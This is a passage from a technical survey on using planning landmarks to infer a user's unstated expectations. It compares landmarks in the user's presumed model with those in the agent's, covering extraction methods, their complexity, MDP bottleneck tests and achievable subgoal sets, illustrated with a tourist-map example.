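The labels give natural orderings directly. If $A$ is in the label of $B$, then $A$ comes before $B$, so the museum's label gives the sequence port, ferry, old town. For a greedy-necessary ordering, Keyder and colleagues look at the actions that add $B$ and discard any whose own label already contains $B$, since they can't be the first to add it. Any preconditions shared by all the remaining actions must be true immediately before $B$ first becomes true. If the map had no beach, for example, the walk back from the port to the market would have the market in its own label, so the first visit to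 the market would have to come straight from the hotel.

Users can take the order of landmarks for granted, as well as the landmarks themselves. Suppose a manager asks an agent to get a contract signed, believing that the company's software won't release a contract for signature until a lawyer has reviewed it. But the agent can send the contract out immediately and get the review afterwards. Both landmarks would then become true, but the review would come too late to be useful. Tulli and colleagues require a policy to visit every implicit subgoal, in any order, so their definition would accept this plan. An agent that kept the orderings between landmarks could notice the problem.

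Hoffmann and colleagues also find "reasonable orders", which plans don't have to follow. $A$ comes reasonably before $B$ if a plan that achieves $B$ first would have to undo it to achieve $A$ and then achieve $B$ again. For example, it makes sense to load a parcel onto a truck before driving the truck to the airport, but the truck could also drive there empty, go back for the parcel and return. A user who counts on such an order is relying on the agent to choose it, since a plan can succeed without it.

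### Taking several facts together

The delete relaxation can hide a landmark that depends on an action undoing something. Keyder and colleagues give an example with three blocks. Block A stands on block B, with block C beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The hand can hold only one block, so it has to pick up A and put it on the table before it can lift B. A can't go on C because B has to go there.

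In the relaxed task, the hand still counts as empty after picking up A, so it can lift B immediately. A also still counts as standing on B, so A needs no further action. The relaxed test therefore doesn't find that A must stand on the table at some point.

Keyder and colleagues get around this by translating the task into a new one whose facts are sets of up to $m$ original facts. With $m = 2$, one of the new facts is "B is clear and the hand is empty". The new task has no delete effects, but it still takes account of what the original actions delete. For each original action $a$, it has several versions, each of which carries along a set $C$ of at most $m - 1$ facts that the action neither adds nor deletes:

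$$pre(a_C) = \{S \subseteq pre(a) \cup C : |S| \le m\}, \qquad add(a_C) = \{S \subseteq add(a) \cup C : |S| \le m\}.$$

Lifting A off B makes B clear, but it deletes "the hand is empty", so no version of that action can keep that fact true. The pair "B is clear and the hand is empty" therefore becomes true only after the hand lets go of A. Label propagation on this new task shows that A must be on the table.

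It also finds conjunctive landmarks, which are sets of facts that must be true at the same time. In the blocks example, one is "B is on C and A is on the table". With a large enough $m$, the method finds every causal landmark of the original task, but the new task grows exponentially with $m$.

### Learning landmarks from solved tasks

All the methods so far work from the preconditions and effects in a single model. In *Revisiting Landmarks*, Hanou, Dumančić and de Weerdt (2025) instead learn landmarks from a set of solved tasks. These landmarks apply to all similar objects rather than to particular ones, and can describe steps that a plan repeats. *From domain-landmark graph learning to problem-landmark graph generation* (2025) describes a method that stores learned landmark information for a whole type of task, then fits it to a new task by working backwards from the goal and forwards from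 the start.

These methods are less suited to finding a user's unstated wishes, because their results depend on whose plans they learn from. An agent that learned from its own trips would find metro stations, which the tourist has never heard of. To find the port, it would need plans made with the tourist's map. Even then, a fact that appears in every example might be avoidable. If all the examples happened to go through the market, the market would look like a landmark.

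### Models with chance outcomes

In a Markov decision process, an action can have several possible outcomes, so removing actions is more complicated. Tulli and colleagues first turn each possible outcome into a separate action, a step called determinisation. Taking a ferry that usually sails to the old town but sometimes turns back becomes two actions, one for each outcome. The bottleneck states stay the same because the same sequences of states can lead to the goal in both versions.

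Tulli and colleagues then test each state by penalising it. For a state $s_i$, they define the reward

$$R(s) = \begin{cases} n & \text{if } s = s_i,\\ p & \text{if } s \in S_G,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $n$ is negative, $p$ is positive and $|n| > p$. The state is a bottleneck unless the best policy has a positive value at the start.

Suppose $p = 1$, $n = -2$ and the discount factor is 0.9. In the test for the market, the best policy takes the tourist along the beach and reaches the museum after five moves, so its value is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. This is positive, so the market isn't a bottleneck. In the test for the port, a trip that passes through it after two moves incurs a penalty worth $-2 \times 0.9^2 = -1.62$. The museum still adds 0.59, for a total of about −1.03. Walking between the hotel and the beach forever is better, because it is worth 0. The best value isn't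 positive, so the port is a bottleneck.

The condition $|n| > p$ is enough because the tourist reaches the tested state before the goal, so discounting shrinks the penalty less than the reward. No trip through the tested state can therefore have a positive total return.

Without determinisation, the penalty test would treat unlikely routes as impossible. Suppose a shuttle bus is the only way out of the hotel, and it takes guests to the market four times out of five and to the beach the other time. The market isn't a bottleneck, because some trips avoid it. But in the original model the tourist can't choose where the bus goes, and taking it has an average value of about −0.85 when the market carries the penalty, so the test would wrongly report a bottleneck. After determinisation, "take the bus to the beach" is a separate action, and the value goes back up to 0.59.

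An ordinary search gives the same answer as the penalty test. It deletes the tested state from the determinised model and checks whether any path still leads from the start to the goal. The start has a positive value in the penalty test exactly when such a path exists.

*Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (Chan, Roberts and Nau, 2025) uses determinisation to find landmark facts as well as states. It proves that any landmark of the determinised task is also a landmark of the original MDP, and that the three orderings carry over. An agent can therefore determinise an MDP and then use any extraction method for ordinary planning tasks.

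### Why whole states are a narrower net

On the city map, as in a maze, bottleneck states and landmark facts coincide. If the model also records whether it is morning or afternoon, the tourist's map has 14 reachable states, two for each of the seven places the tourist can reach. This assumes that the tourist starts in the morning and can wait anywhere until the afternoon, and that the ferry runs all day.

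Neither "at the port in the morning" nor "at the port in the afternoon" is a bottleneck, because the tourist can leave the hotel after lunch or be at the museum before noon. The same is true of the ferry and the old town. The only bottleneck state is the start, so an agent that looks for whole states has no candidates.

The tourist still has to pass through the port. Removing the two walks that lead there makes the museum unreachable at every time of day, so "at the port" remains a landmark. The penalty test can also find this landmark if it penalises all the states where the tourist is at the port together, rather than one at a time.

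A whole state does contain some information that separate facts lose. If the last ferry left before noon, the tourist would have to be at the port in the morning, so "at the port in the morning" would be a bottleneck state. A list of single facts would include "at the port" and "it is morning" but wouldn't show that they have to be true at the same time. An agent could then satisfy them at different times by visiting the port in the afternoon, after the fish market the tourist wanted to see had closed.

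Conjunctive landmarks solve this problem without requiring the rest of the state to match. If the model also recorded whether the tourist had bought a postcard, "at the port in the morning" would no longer be a single state, and the bottleneck at the port would disappear. But being at the port and it being morning would still together form a landmark, which the method of Keyder and colleagues would find with $m = 2$.

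### Checking that the user's model has a plan

Every fact is a landmark when a task has no plan, so an agent can't trust any of these tests until it knows the goal is reachable. Suppose a designer makes the tourist's map by deleting the metro from the agent's map but forgets to add the ferry, so no route leads to the museum. Every fact passes the removal test. In label propagation, the museum keeps all eight facts in its label. In the penalty test, the start never has a positive value, so every state looks like a bottleneck.

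The agent might then ask whether the tourist minds missing the market, the beach or even the station, which isn't on the tourist's map. To avoid this, the agent should look for a plan in the user's full model before it tests anything, and correct the model if no plan exists.

A plan in the relaxed task doesn't guarantee a plan in the real one. Suppose the tourist has one coin, and the ferry and the museum each cost a coin. In the relaxed task, paying for the ferry doesn't use up the coin, so the trip looks possible. The list of landmarks would look normal even though the model has no real plan.

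A real plan also reduces the number of facts to test, because a landmark has to be true at some point in every plan. If the plan goes from the hotel to the beach, the port, the ferry, the old town and the museum, the market and the station can't be landmarks. Apart from the start and the goal, four facts remain to be tested, and the beach is the only one that isn't a landmark.

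## What extraction costs and what fast methods miss

A few removal tests are enough to identify the landmarks on the tourist's map, but in a large model even one exact test can take too long. Hoffmann and colleagues proved that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time. No known method solves PSPACE-complete problems quickly in all cases.

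### Why the exact test is hard

The first half of the proof shows that finding landmarks is no harder than planning. The removal test checks whether a task still has a plan after certain actions are removed, which takes little memory. A program can guess one action after another and remember only the current state and the number of steps so far. With $n$ facts there are at most $2^n$ states, so the program can stop after $2^n$ steps, and counting that high takes only about $n$ bits. By a standard theorem, a systematic search can replace the guessing without using much more memory.

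The second half shows that finding landmarks is no easier than planning. Take any planning task with initial state $I$ and goal $G$. Add two new facts, $F$ and $L$, let only $F$ be true at the start, and add three actions:

| New action | Precondition | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the original task | $F$ | every fact in $I$ | $F$ |
| Take the bypass | $F$ | $L$ | $F$ |
| Finish the bypass | $L$ | every fact in $G$ | nothing |

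Every plan must start with one of the first two actions, and both delete $F$, so a plan can use only one of them. The bypass always reaches the goal and makes $L$ true. The other action can lead to the goal only if the original task has a plan. $L$ is therefore a landmark exactly when the original task has no plan. A fast landmark test could also be used to decide quickly whether any given task has a plan, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

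Finding the order of landmarks is just as hard. Karpas and Richter list natural, necessary, greedy-necessary and reasonable orderings as PSPACE-complete too.

### What the relaxed test gives up

The relaxed test is fast because facts never become false. Each round of the reachability check either adds a fact or ends the check, so a model with $n$ facts needs at most $n$ rounds. If the program keeps count of how many of each action's preconditions are still unmet, it has to process each precondition and add effect only once. For a model with 1,000 facts and 10,000 actions, where each action's preconditions and add effects total six, one test takes about 60,000 simple steps. Testing every fact takes about 60 million, which a computer can do in seconds.

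The relaxed test reports no false landmarks if the task has a plan, but it misses some real ones. In the three-block example from Keyder and colleagues, the hand has to move A off B before it can lift B. Apart from facts in the initial state or the goal, label propagation finds only "B is clear" and "holding B". When Keyder and colleagues apply label propagation to pairs of facts, it also finds "holding A" and "A is on the table".

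Label propagation without pairs misses these two landmarks for different reasons. It misses "A is on the table" because the hand never has to put A down in the relaxed task. The relaxed removal test misses this landmark for the same reason.

"Holding A" is missing because label propagation finds only causal landmarks. In the relaxed task, A still counts as standing on B, so no later step requires the hand to hold it. But lifting A is the only way to clear B, so the goal is unreachable without the actions that put A in the hand. The relaxed removal test therefore finds "holding A" without using pairs.

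Keyder and colleagues counted the causal landmarks their method found in standard planning domains and compared the counts with those from the back-chaining method of Richter, Helmert and Westphal. The last three columns below show the average ratio to the back-chaining count.

| Domain | Back-chaining count | Labels on single facts | Labels on pairs, counting single facts | Labels on pairs, counting pairs too |
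|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics-1998 (parcel delivery) | 816 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.45 |
| Blocks | 1,444 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 8.36 |
| PSR Small (restoring a power supply) | 550 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 7.32 |
| Freecell (a card game) | 4,110 | 1.26 | 1.27 | 15.33 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 605 | 2.73 | 5.25 | 43.02 |

Using pairs doesn't change the number of single-fact landmarks found in parcel delivery, but nearly doubles it in Sokoban. A likely reason is that a Sokoban player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless move can block the way permanently.

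Extracting landmark pairs takes a lot of time and memory, and on some airport and Freecell tasks it exceeded the limit of 30 minutes or 2 GB. The planner also solved fewer tasks overall with the pairs (454 of 951) than with the back-chaining landmarks (476). This lower total matters less for finding unstated wishes, because a planner has to keep track of its landmarks in every state it examines, whereas an agent can extract the user's landmarks once and then stop.

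Relaxation doesn't make every kind of planning model easy. In hierarchical planning, a planner uses fixed recipes to break large jobs into smaller ones, such as breaking "hire someone" into advertising, interviewing and checking references. Höller and Bercher, in *Landmark Extraction in HTN Planning*, prove that no program can decide in every case whether something is a landmark of such a model. Even when actions delete nothing, the question is NP-complete, so no known method answers it quickly in all cases. Their method is fast, reports only real landmarks and found more than twice as many as an earlier method, but it can't find them all. An agent whose presumed model of the user consists of recipes would have to accept missing some landmarks.

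### How much the fast methods find

*The More the Merrier?!* (Gusmao, Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2020) compares five landmark extractors for goal recognition, the task of inferring someone's goal from their observed actions. The table gives averages for problems without misleading observations. The times are for runs in which the program was given every action.

| Extractor | Landmarks | Share of the exhaustive count | Time per run |
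|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive relaxed test | 36.9 | 100% | 6.9 s |
| Richter and colleagues' back-chaining | 23.5 | 64% | 6.9 s |
| Keyder and colleagues' sets of facts | 20.6 | 56% | 24.0 s |
| Zhu and Givan's labels | 19.9 | 54% | 6.9 s |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' back-chaining | 18.8 | 51% | 13.7 s |

"Exhaustive" here means the program tests every fact, but in the relaxed task. It would still miss "A is on the table".

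The times cover the whole recognition run, including extraction, so they don't show how long extraction takes alone. They also depend on how well someone wrote each program, since Hoffmann and colleagues' method took twice as long as the exhaustive test despite checking fewer facts. Still, the exhaustive test stayed within a tenth of a second of the two other fastest methods, however many observed actions the program received, so testing every fact seems to have added very little time.

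The landmark counts should be treated with some caution, because some of the 36.9 may be facts in the initial state, which no user needs to ask for. In *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited*, Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2023) used the same exhaustive extractor and recognised goals more accurately when they ignored these facts. An agent looking for unstated wishes should ignore them too.

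The same problem affects a more recent comparison in *From domain-landmark graph learning to problem-landmark graph generation*. It tests the LAMA planner's extractor and Keyder and colleagues' method with pairs, measuring what share of the landmarks from an exhaustive relaxed test each one found. LAMA's extractor found 93% in the blocks domain, 53% in the bartending domain, 14% in a domain about lifts and only 5% in Grid, where a robot collects keys to open locked squares. The method with pairs found 100%, 56%, 16% and 7% in the same four domains.

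Under the paper's definition, every fact in the initial state is a landmark. In Grid, the initial state must list which squares are next to each other. The 5% therefore probably makes LAMA's extractor look worse than it is, though the paper doesn't give the separate figures needed to check this.

Gusmao and colleagues found that more landmarks didn't always make goal recognition more accurate. A goal recogniser needs facts that distinguish one goal from another, and many landmarks are common to several goals. An agent looking for unstated wishes doesn't know in advance which landmarks the user cares about, so it has more reason to extract them all.

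### Things that people want for their own sake

Planners lose little by ignoring incidental landmarks. Many of them estimate the distance to the goal by counting the landmarks still to come, and a fact that a necessary action makes true anyway adds little information beyond the action itself. But people often want things even when no later step depends on them.

Suppose again that the ferry ride on the tourist's map adds a view of the harbour. Suppose also, for this example only, that the agent's map has no metro and that a new, windowless ferry has replaced the old one. The port, the ferry and the old town are then landmarks in both models. If the agent extracted only causal landmarks from the tourist's model, it would find that every plan meets all of them. It would then book the crossing, and the tourist would miss the view.

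The relaxed removal test makes the view a candidate. No action on the agent's map adds it, so the agent can warn the tourist before the trip.

### Which mistakes go unnoticed

Missing a landmark does far more harm in the user's presumed model than in the other model. The missed fact never becomes a candidate requirement, so the agent doesn't plan for it or ask about it. The user believes it will happen anyway and has no reason to mention it. Nobody notices the omission until the tourist has reached the museum without seeing the harbour.

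Missing a landmark of the agent's own model does little harm. The agent looks for landmarks there so that it can set aside candidates that every plan will meet. If it misses one, it checks whether a plan can meet that candidate. The check succeeds because every plan does, so the agent wastes only some computing time.

False landmarks have the opposite pattern. In the user's model, a false landmark only adds a candidate that the user never counted on, which may lead to an unnecessary check or question. In the agent's model, it leads the agent to treat an avoidable fact as certain and stop protecting it.

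| | Missed landmark | False landmark |
|---|---|---|
| User's presumed model | The user may silently lose something they wanted | Unnecessary check or question |
| Agent's model | Unnecessary check | The user may silently lose something they wanted |

For the user's model, the exhaustive relaxed test is therefore the best default. It's fast enough to run on every fact, it finds incidental landmarks as well as causal ones, and it reports no false ones if the model has a plan. For the agent's model, any method that reports only real landmarks will do, even if it misses many.

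The agent can also reduce the misses that relaxation causes by listing the facts in one of the user's plans that the relaxed test didn't confirm, then running the exact removal test on each with a time limit. If a test times out, the agent should keep that fact as a candidate, because wrongly keeping it does less harm than wrongly dropping it.

### When the agent can list every state

Exact answers take little compute when a model is small enough for the agent to list all its states and transitions. In graph theory, a state $d$ dominates a state $v$ if every path from the start to $v$ passes through $d$, so bottleneck states are exactly the dominators of the goal. If there are several goal states, the agent can add one artificial end state that they all lead to and find that state's dominators.

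Tulli and colleagues solve a separate MDP for each state they test, so a maze with 10,000 positions can require solving up to 10,000 MDPs for each possible user model. A standard dominator algorithm, of the kind compilers use to analyse programs, finds the dominators of every state in one nearly linear-time run per user model.

A simpler method is enough when there is only one goal:

1. Find any path from the start to the goal that doesn't repeat a state.
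2. Search outwards from the start. Whenever the search meets a state on the path, stop there and note which of these states is furthest along.
3. Continue the search through any state on the path that comes before the furthest one, since the search has found a way around it.
4. When there is nowhere left to search, the furthest state is a bottleneck, because nothing before it leads past it. Resume the search from that state.

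One path on the tourist's map runs from the hotel through the beach, port, ferry and old town to the museum. From the hotel, the search reaches the beach and the market, which isn't on the path. The market leads to the port, so the beach is avoidable. No place before the port leads directly to a place beyond it, so the port is a bottleneck. After the port, each place has only one way forward, so the ferry and the old town are bottlenecks too. The search follows each transition only once.

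Dominators are whole states, so finding them doesn't settle which single facts are landmarks. To test a single fact exactly, the agent can remove every state in which that fact is true and check whether the goal is still reachable. This finds incidental landmarks and those that depend on delete effects. In the three-block task, which has only 22 states, removing those in which A is on the table leaves no path to the goal, so that fact is a landmark.

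A model with 20 facts has at most about a million states, so 20 searches, one per fact, are enough to determine which facts are landmarks. With 30 facts, the limit is above a billion states. Each search takes time proportional to the size of the state graph, which can double with each added fact, so this method doesn't get around the PSPACE result.

### What lifted and learned landmarks no longer guarantee

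An ordinary landmark specifies particular objects, such as "the truck carries parcel 1". A lifted landmark leaves at least one object open, as in "the truck carries some parcel". If it comes from a sound analysis of a model, it can be just as certain as an ordinary landmark, but it doesn't identify which parcel the truck has to carry.

Landmarks learned from examples are uncertain, because a pattern that held in every example may fail in a new task. The method in *From domain-landmark graph learning to problem-landmark graph generation* replaces the objects in its example landmarks with variables and records how often each ordering occurs.

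In the paper's tests, the method learned from four tasks in each domain and then proposed landmarks for ten others. When it learned from LAMA's landmarks, more than 90% of the facts it proposed were real landmarks in 9 of the 11 domains, but in Grid only 79% were. In every domain, it found more of the exhaustive test's landmarks than LAMA's extractor did, probably in part because it starts by listing every initial fact. It needed at most about 3.4 seconds for a new task, while extraction with pairs sometimes took hours.

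Hanou and colleagues replace named facts with descriptions of a state, such as "an empty truck is where an undelivered parcel is". In their delivery example, four such landmarks form a loop that repeats until no parcels are left. A user who expects the truck to collect every parcel could then answer one question instead of one per parcel.

These landmarks can make planning much faster. A planner using landmarks that Hanou and colleagues wrote by hand solved all 30 tasks in a domain about serving sandwiches to children, compared with 4 using a standard method. Their learning algorithm looks for descriptions that fit at least one state in every example plan, but doesn't check whether some other plan could avoid them.

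A planner that follows a false landmark wastes some effort but may still reach the goal. An agent can likewise tolerate some false landmarks in the user's presumed model, where learned landmarks can add candidates that the relaxed test missed. But the agent should set a candidate aside only after proving that every plan in its own model will meet it.

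## Comparing the two models and testing what the agent can achieve

The agent can use the landmarks from both models to work out which of the user's expectations are at risk. On the tourist's map, every trip from the hotel to the museum passes through the port, the ferry and the old town. On the agent's map, the metro station is the only place every trip must pass through, because the walks from the hotel lead only to the market, the beach and the port.

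To decide what to do, the agent has to compare the two lists and also test what it can reach, because a place missing from its own list may be easy for it to reach or impossible.

### Sorting the landmarks

| Landmark | On the city maps | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| In both models | Hotel, museum | Nothing, because every plan passes through it |
| In the user's model, and the agent can either reach or avoid it | Port, old town | Include it if the detour is cheap, otherwise ask |
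| In the user's model, but the agent can't reach it on the way to the goal | Ferry | Find out whether the user wants it |
| In the user's model, and reachable alone but not with other candidates | None | Find out which ones the user wants |
| Only in the agent's model | Station | Tell the user before setting off |

Both models share the hotel and the museum as landmarks because they are the start and the goal. If the direct metro line to the museum closed, the old town would also become a landmark of both models, and the agent would no longer need to check that its route included the old town. It would still have to check the order and timing of shared landmarks if those mattered to the user.

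A candidate counts as reachable if it lies on some route from the start to the goal. If the steps down to the port were one-way, the tourist could get to the port but not leave, so the agent couldn't include it in a trip to the museum. When the model has no chance outcomes and is small enough to list every state, the agent can find all the reachable candidates by searching forwards from the start and backwards from the goal. The reachable candidates are the ones that both searches find.

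The ferry fails the test because nothing on the agent's map leads to it. This may not matter, since the tourist may see the ferry only as a way to reach the old town and be glad to skip it. But if they're looking forward to the crossing itself, replanning can't provide it, so Tulli and colleagues have the agent ask about such candidates first.

No candidates conflict on the city maps, but the port and the old town would if the museum closed after six moves. A trip through the port takes six moves and a trip through the old town takes three, but a trip through both takes seven.

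Conversely, a tourist who can't bear to be underground had no reason to say so, because their map doesn't show the metro. The agent can use its own landmarks to find where such an objection would rule out every plan, so it should mention the metro station before the trip.

The agent can also tell the user what its chosen policy always does, even where other policies would do something else. *TLdR* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2020) defines a policy landmark as a fact that is true at some point in every goal-reaching run of a given policy. Every landmark of the model is also a policy landmark, but a policy often has additional ones. In a set of driving problems with flat tyres, the models had no landmarks apart from the start and the goal, while the policies had about six on average.

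People also seem to find policy landmarks useful. Sreedharan and colleagues showed 41 people a policy and asked each to pick four facts for a summary of it. Landmarks made up 76% of the choices. Random picking would have given about 42%, since only five or six of the 13 facts were landmarks. For the tourist, the useful facts in such a summary are the ones their own map doesn't lead them to expect.

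### When to make a detour without asking

The direct trip takes two moves, from the hotel to the station and then to the museum. The shortest trip that includes both the port and the old town takes seven. The tourist walks to the market and then the port, returns to the hotel the same way, takes the metro to the station and then to the old town, and walks to the museum.

| Trip on the agent's map | Moves |
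|---|---|
| Direct | 2 |
| Through the old town | 3 |
| Through the port | 6 |
| Through both | 7 |

Visiting the old town therefore adds one move, and visiting the port adds four. The tourist expected a trip of five moves based on their own map, so a three-move trip through the old town is still shorter than they expected. They are unlikely to complain even if they have no interest in the old town. The port is harder to justify because it makes the trip longer than they expected and takes them back to where they started.

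Tulli and colleagues penalize questions so heavily that a shorter trip can never justify asking one. Their agent would make the seven-move trip without asking. That makes sense when the user's attention matters more than the robot's time, but a tourist who has to do the walking would probably rather answer a question.

A simple calculation can weigh the two. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants a candidate, $d$ the cost of the extra moves and $q$ the cost of asking. Including the candidate without asking always costs $d$. Asking costs $q$, plus $d$ if the user says yes, for an average of $q + pd$. Including it without asking is cheaper when

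$$(1 - p)\,d < q,$$

which means that the moves the agent expects to waste cost less than the question.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the tourist wants each place, and a question is as annoying as two extra moves. Including the old town without asking would waste 0.7 moves on average, which is less than two, so the agent should include it. Including the port would waste 2.8 moves on average, so the agent should ask first.

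The agent could also skip a place without asking, for an expected loss of $p$ times the loss to a user who wanted it. With these numbers, the expected loss from asking about the port is 3.2 moves. Skipping it silently would be better only if missing a port they wanted bothered the tourist less than about 11 extra moves would. The probabilities are the weak point, because neither model contains information about how much anyone likes ports.

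Some detours include actions the user may not be able to undo, such as buying a boat ticket or sending a message. The agent should ask before taking such an action to meet a candidate requirement, even if it adds only one step to the plan.

### What the agent has to guarantee

Once the agent has decided which candidates to include, it needs a policy that is sure to include them. Tulli and colleagues define this for a policy $\pi$ in the agent's model $M^R$ and a set of implicit subgoals $I_G$:

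$$\pi \models_{M^R} I_G \iff \text{every goal-reaching trace of } \pi \text{ from } s_0 \text{ passes through every } s \in I_G.$$

In other words, each implicit subgoal has to be a policy landmark of the agent's policy, so a high probability of reaching it isn't enough. Suppose, for this example only, that the agent's map also has a bus from the hotel. The bus goes to the old town 19 times out of 20, but otherwise a road closure sends it straight to the museum. A policy that takes the metro to the old town guarantees a visit there, but one that takes the bus doesn't.

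The definition has a loophole because it restricts only the runs that reach the goal. A policy that walks the tourist back and forth between the hotel and the beach forever has no such runs, so it satisfies the definition for any set of subgoals, even one that includes the nonexistent ferry. The agent has to require the goal as well.

The agent also has to decide how reliably the policy must reach the goal. Requiring only a nonzero chance would allow a policy that gets one tourist in a thousand to the museum. The agent could instead require what Sreedharan and colleagues call a proper policy, which reaches the goal with probability one. Some tasks have no proper policy, for example if a strike might close every route. The agent could then require that including the subgoals doesn't reduce the best achievable chance of reaching the goal.

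### Giving the agent a memory

The seven-move trip visits the hotel twice. The tourist has to walk to the market the first time and take the metro the second. But Tulli and colleagues define a policy as a rule that chooses an action from the current state alone, so it has to choose the same action at the hotel every time. If it chooses the market, the tourist never gets on the metro, and if it chooses the metro, the tourist never sees the port. No policy of this kind can get the tourist to both the port and the museum.

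Their test for whether a set of subgoals is achievable avoids this problem by adding one memory bit per subgoal to the state. The bit for the port starts at 0, switches to 1 when the tourist leaves the port, and stays at 1. "At the hotel, port not yet visited" and "at the hotel, port visited" are then different states, so the policy can choose a different action in each.

This gives the agent a policy that depends on where it has already been. Tulli and colleagues state that the test succeeds exactly when the original model has a policy that achieves the subgoals. The hotel example shows that this is true only if policies in the original model may also depend on where the agent has been.

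Each bit doubles the number of states. For the port and the old town, the eight places on the city map become 8 × 2² = 32 states. Tulli and colleagues' larger mazes have 64 states and about 12 candidates, which makes

$$64 \times 2^{12} = 262{,}144$$

states, and a thirteenth candidate would make it more than half a million. Some of these states are impossible, such as being at the hotel after visiting a place that has no way back, so a search that builds states only as it reaches them may need far fewer.

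In the enlarged model, the agent gets a positive reward only for reaching the goal with every bit at 1. It finds the policy with the highest value, then checks whether any run of that policy reaches the goal but misses a subgoal. The check uses the determinised model, in which each chance outcome is a separate action, and allows only the actions that the policy chooses.

The check is necessary because a policy can have a high value without guaranteeing anything. But the check can also fail when a suitable policy exists. Suppose a complete trip is worth 1, a trip that misses the old town is worth 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The metro through the old town takes three moves, so its value is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. The bus completes the trip in two moves with probability 0.95, so its value is $0.95 \times 0.9^2 \approx 0.770$. The agent picks the bus, finds that some trips miss the old town,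 and wrongly concludes that it can't guarantee a visit.

In the 2025 preprint, Tulli and colleagues give incomplete trips a negative reward. A penalty of 1 is just enough here, because it lowers the value of the bus to about 0.725. If the closure happened only one time in 100, the penalty would have to exceed 8.

A negative reward creates another problem when a subgoal is unreachable. No trip to the museum can include the ferry, so every arrival incurs the penalty and the best policy is never to arrive. The check then finds no run that reaches the museum without the ferry, so the ferry passes the check. To avoid this, the agent should first confirm that the best policy has a positive value.

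The agent can avoid both problems by doing without rewards:

1. In the enlarged model, treat only complete arrivals as the goal.
2. Remove every state from which no complete arrival is possible.
3. Remove every action that might lead to a removed state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

If the start is still there at the end, some policy makes a complete trip with probability one. In the bus example, this procedure keeps the metro and removes the bus, because the bus might lead to the museum without the old town.

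Ordinary planning tasks have no chance outcomes, so the agent can use a standard planner instead. *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) adds marker facts such as "has been at the port", which become true when the tourist gets there and never become false. If the agent adds the markers to the goal, any plan the planner finds will include every subgoal. The planning problem may still be hard, but the planner doesn't have to list every combination in advance.

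Sreedharan and colleagues' markers can also enforce an order, because a marker can require the markers for earlier landmarks to come first. An agent that had to get a contract reviewed before sending it for signature could use this to reject a plan with those steps reversed.

### Finding the largest sets the agent can achieve

If the agent can't achieve all the candidates together, it needs to know which combinations it can achieve. Tulli and colleagues look for maximal jointly achievable sets, which one policy can achieve but which would become unachievable with any other candidate added.

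Their pseudocode starts with all the candidates. If the agent can achieve them all together, the procedure returns that set. Otherwise, it removes each candidate in turn and calls itself on each smaller set. They write that the search confirms a set is maximal by trying to add the remaining candidates, but the pseudocode doesn't include this step.

On the city map, the search starts with {port, ferry, old town}, which is unachievable because of the ferry. Removing the ferry leaves {port, old town}, which is achievable and maximal. But the search also removes the port first, leaving {ferry, old town}. This set is unachievable too, and removing the ferry leaves {old town}. The search finds {port} and the empty set in the same way, so it returns four sets, only one of which is maximal.

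The repair is to remove every set that lies inside another. If $\mathcal{I}$ is the collection of sets that the search returns, the agent should keep

$$\mathcal{I}_{max} = \{S \in \mathcal{I} : \text{there is no } S' \in \mathcal{I} \text{ with } S \subsetneq S'\}.$$

This loses no maximal sets, because all the larger sets on the way down to each one are unachievable, so the search can't stop before reaching it. The pseudocode also has a smaller error in the line that combines the results, which merges the members of the sets instead of collecting the sets themselves.

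The surplus sets don't affect when the agent can stop asking questions, because that depends on whether a set fits inside any set on the list. But an agent that picked a set from the list and planned for it might choose {port} and skip the old town for no reason.

The search also repeats work, because it can reach the same set by removing candidates in different orders. On the city map, it runs ten tests on eight different sets. With 12 candidates that all conflict with one another, it would run about 823 million tests, although there are only 4,096 different sets.

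*A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) avoids this repetition in a similar search. It studies tasks in which a planner can't achieve every goal and a user asks why the plan leaves one out. Its "systematic weakening" also removes one goal at a time, but it stores the results and never tests the same set twice. "Systematic strengthening" starts with the empty set and adds goals instead, which is quicker when only small sets are achievable. In both methods, the number of planner calls can still grow exponentially with the number of goals.

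An agent can save more work by first testing each candidate alone. No set containing the ferry is achievable, so the agent can drop the ferry and test {port, old town} next. This takes four tests instead of ten.

When actions have only one possible outcome, a single search can replace all the separate tests. The agent adds one memory bit per candidate to the state and finds every version of the goal it can reach. The bits in each version show which candidates the route to it included. On the city map, the search reaches the museum with no candidates visited, with only the port, with only the old town, and with both. With 64 original states and 12 candidates, the search covers at most 262,144 states.

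If the candidates are also whole states, the agent doesn't need memory bits. One trip can include every candidate if and only if each lies on some route from the start to the goal and, for any two candidates, at least one can be reached from the other. The agent therefore only has to check pairs, and 12 candidates make 66 pairs.

Checking pairs isn't enough when the candidates are facts, because many different states can make a fact true. In an example from Eifler and colleagues, a truck has three packages to deliver and enough fuel to deliver any two of them, but not all three.

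Eifler and colleagues would describe the three deliveries as a minimal unsolvable goal subset, a set the agent can't achieve even though it can achieve every smaller set inside it. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) pairs these conflicts with minimal correction sets, the smallest sets of goals the agent can drop to make the rest achievable. A correction set must include at least one goal from every conflict, and the goals that remain after dropping it form a maximal achievable set.

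If the museum closed after six moves, the tourist's candidates would have two conflicts, {ferry} and {port, old town}. The agent would have to drop the ferry and either the port or the old town, leaving {port} and {old town} as the maximal achievable sets. The conflicts are easier to explain than these sets. The agent can tell the tourist that the ferry no longer runs and that there isn't time for both the port and the old town.

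### Earlier uses of landmarks across two models

Sreedharan and colleagues devised their marker facts for a different purpose: to explain to people why a robot can't do something. Their work is the closest earlier use of landmarks with separate models for a person and a robot. In their example, a rover has to collect a rock sample and a soil sample, but reports that it can't. The mission controller doesn't know that the ground near the rock is too rough to cross, and asks why the rover doesn't just collect the rock from one place and the soil from another.

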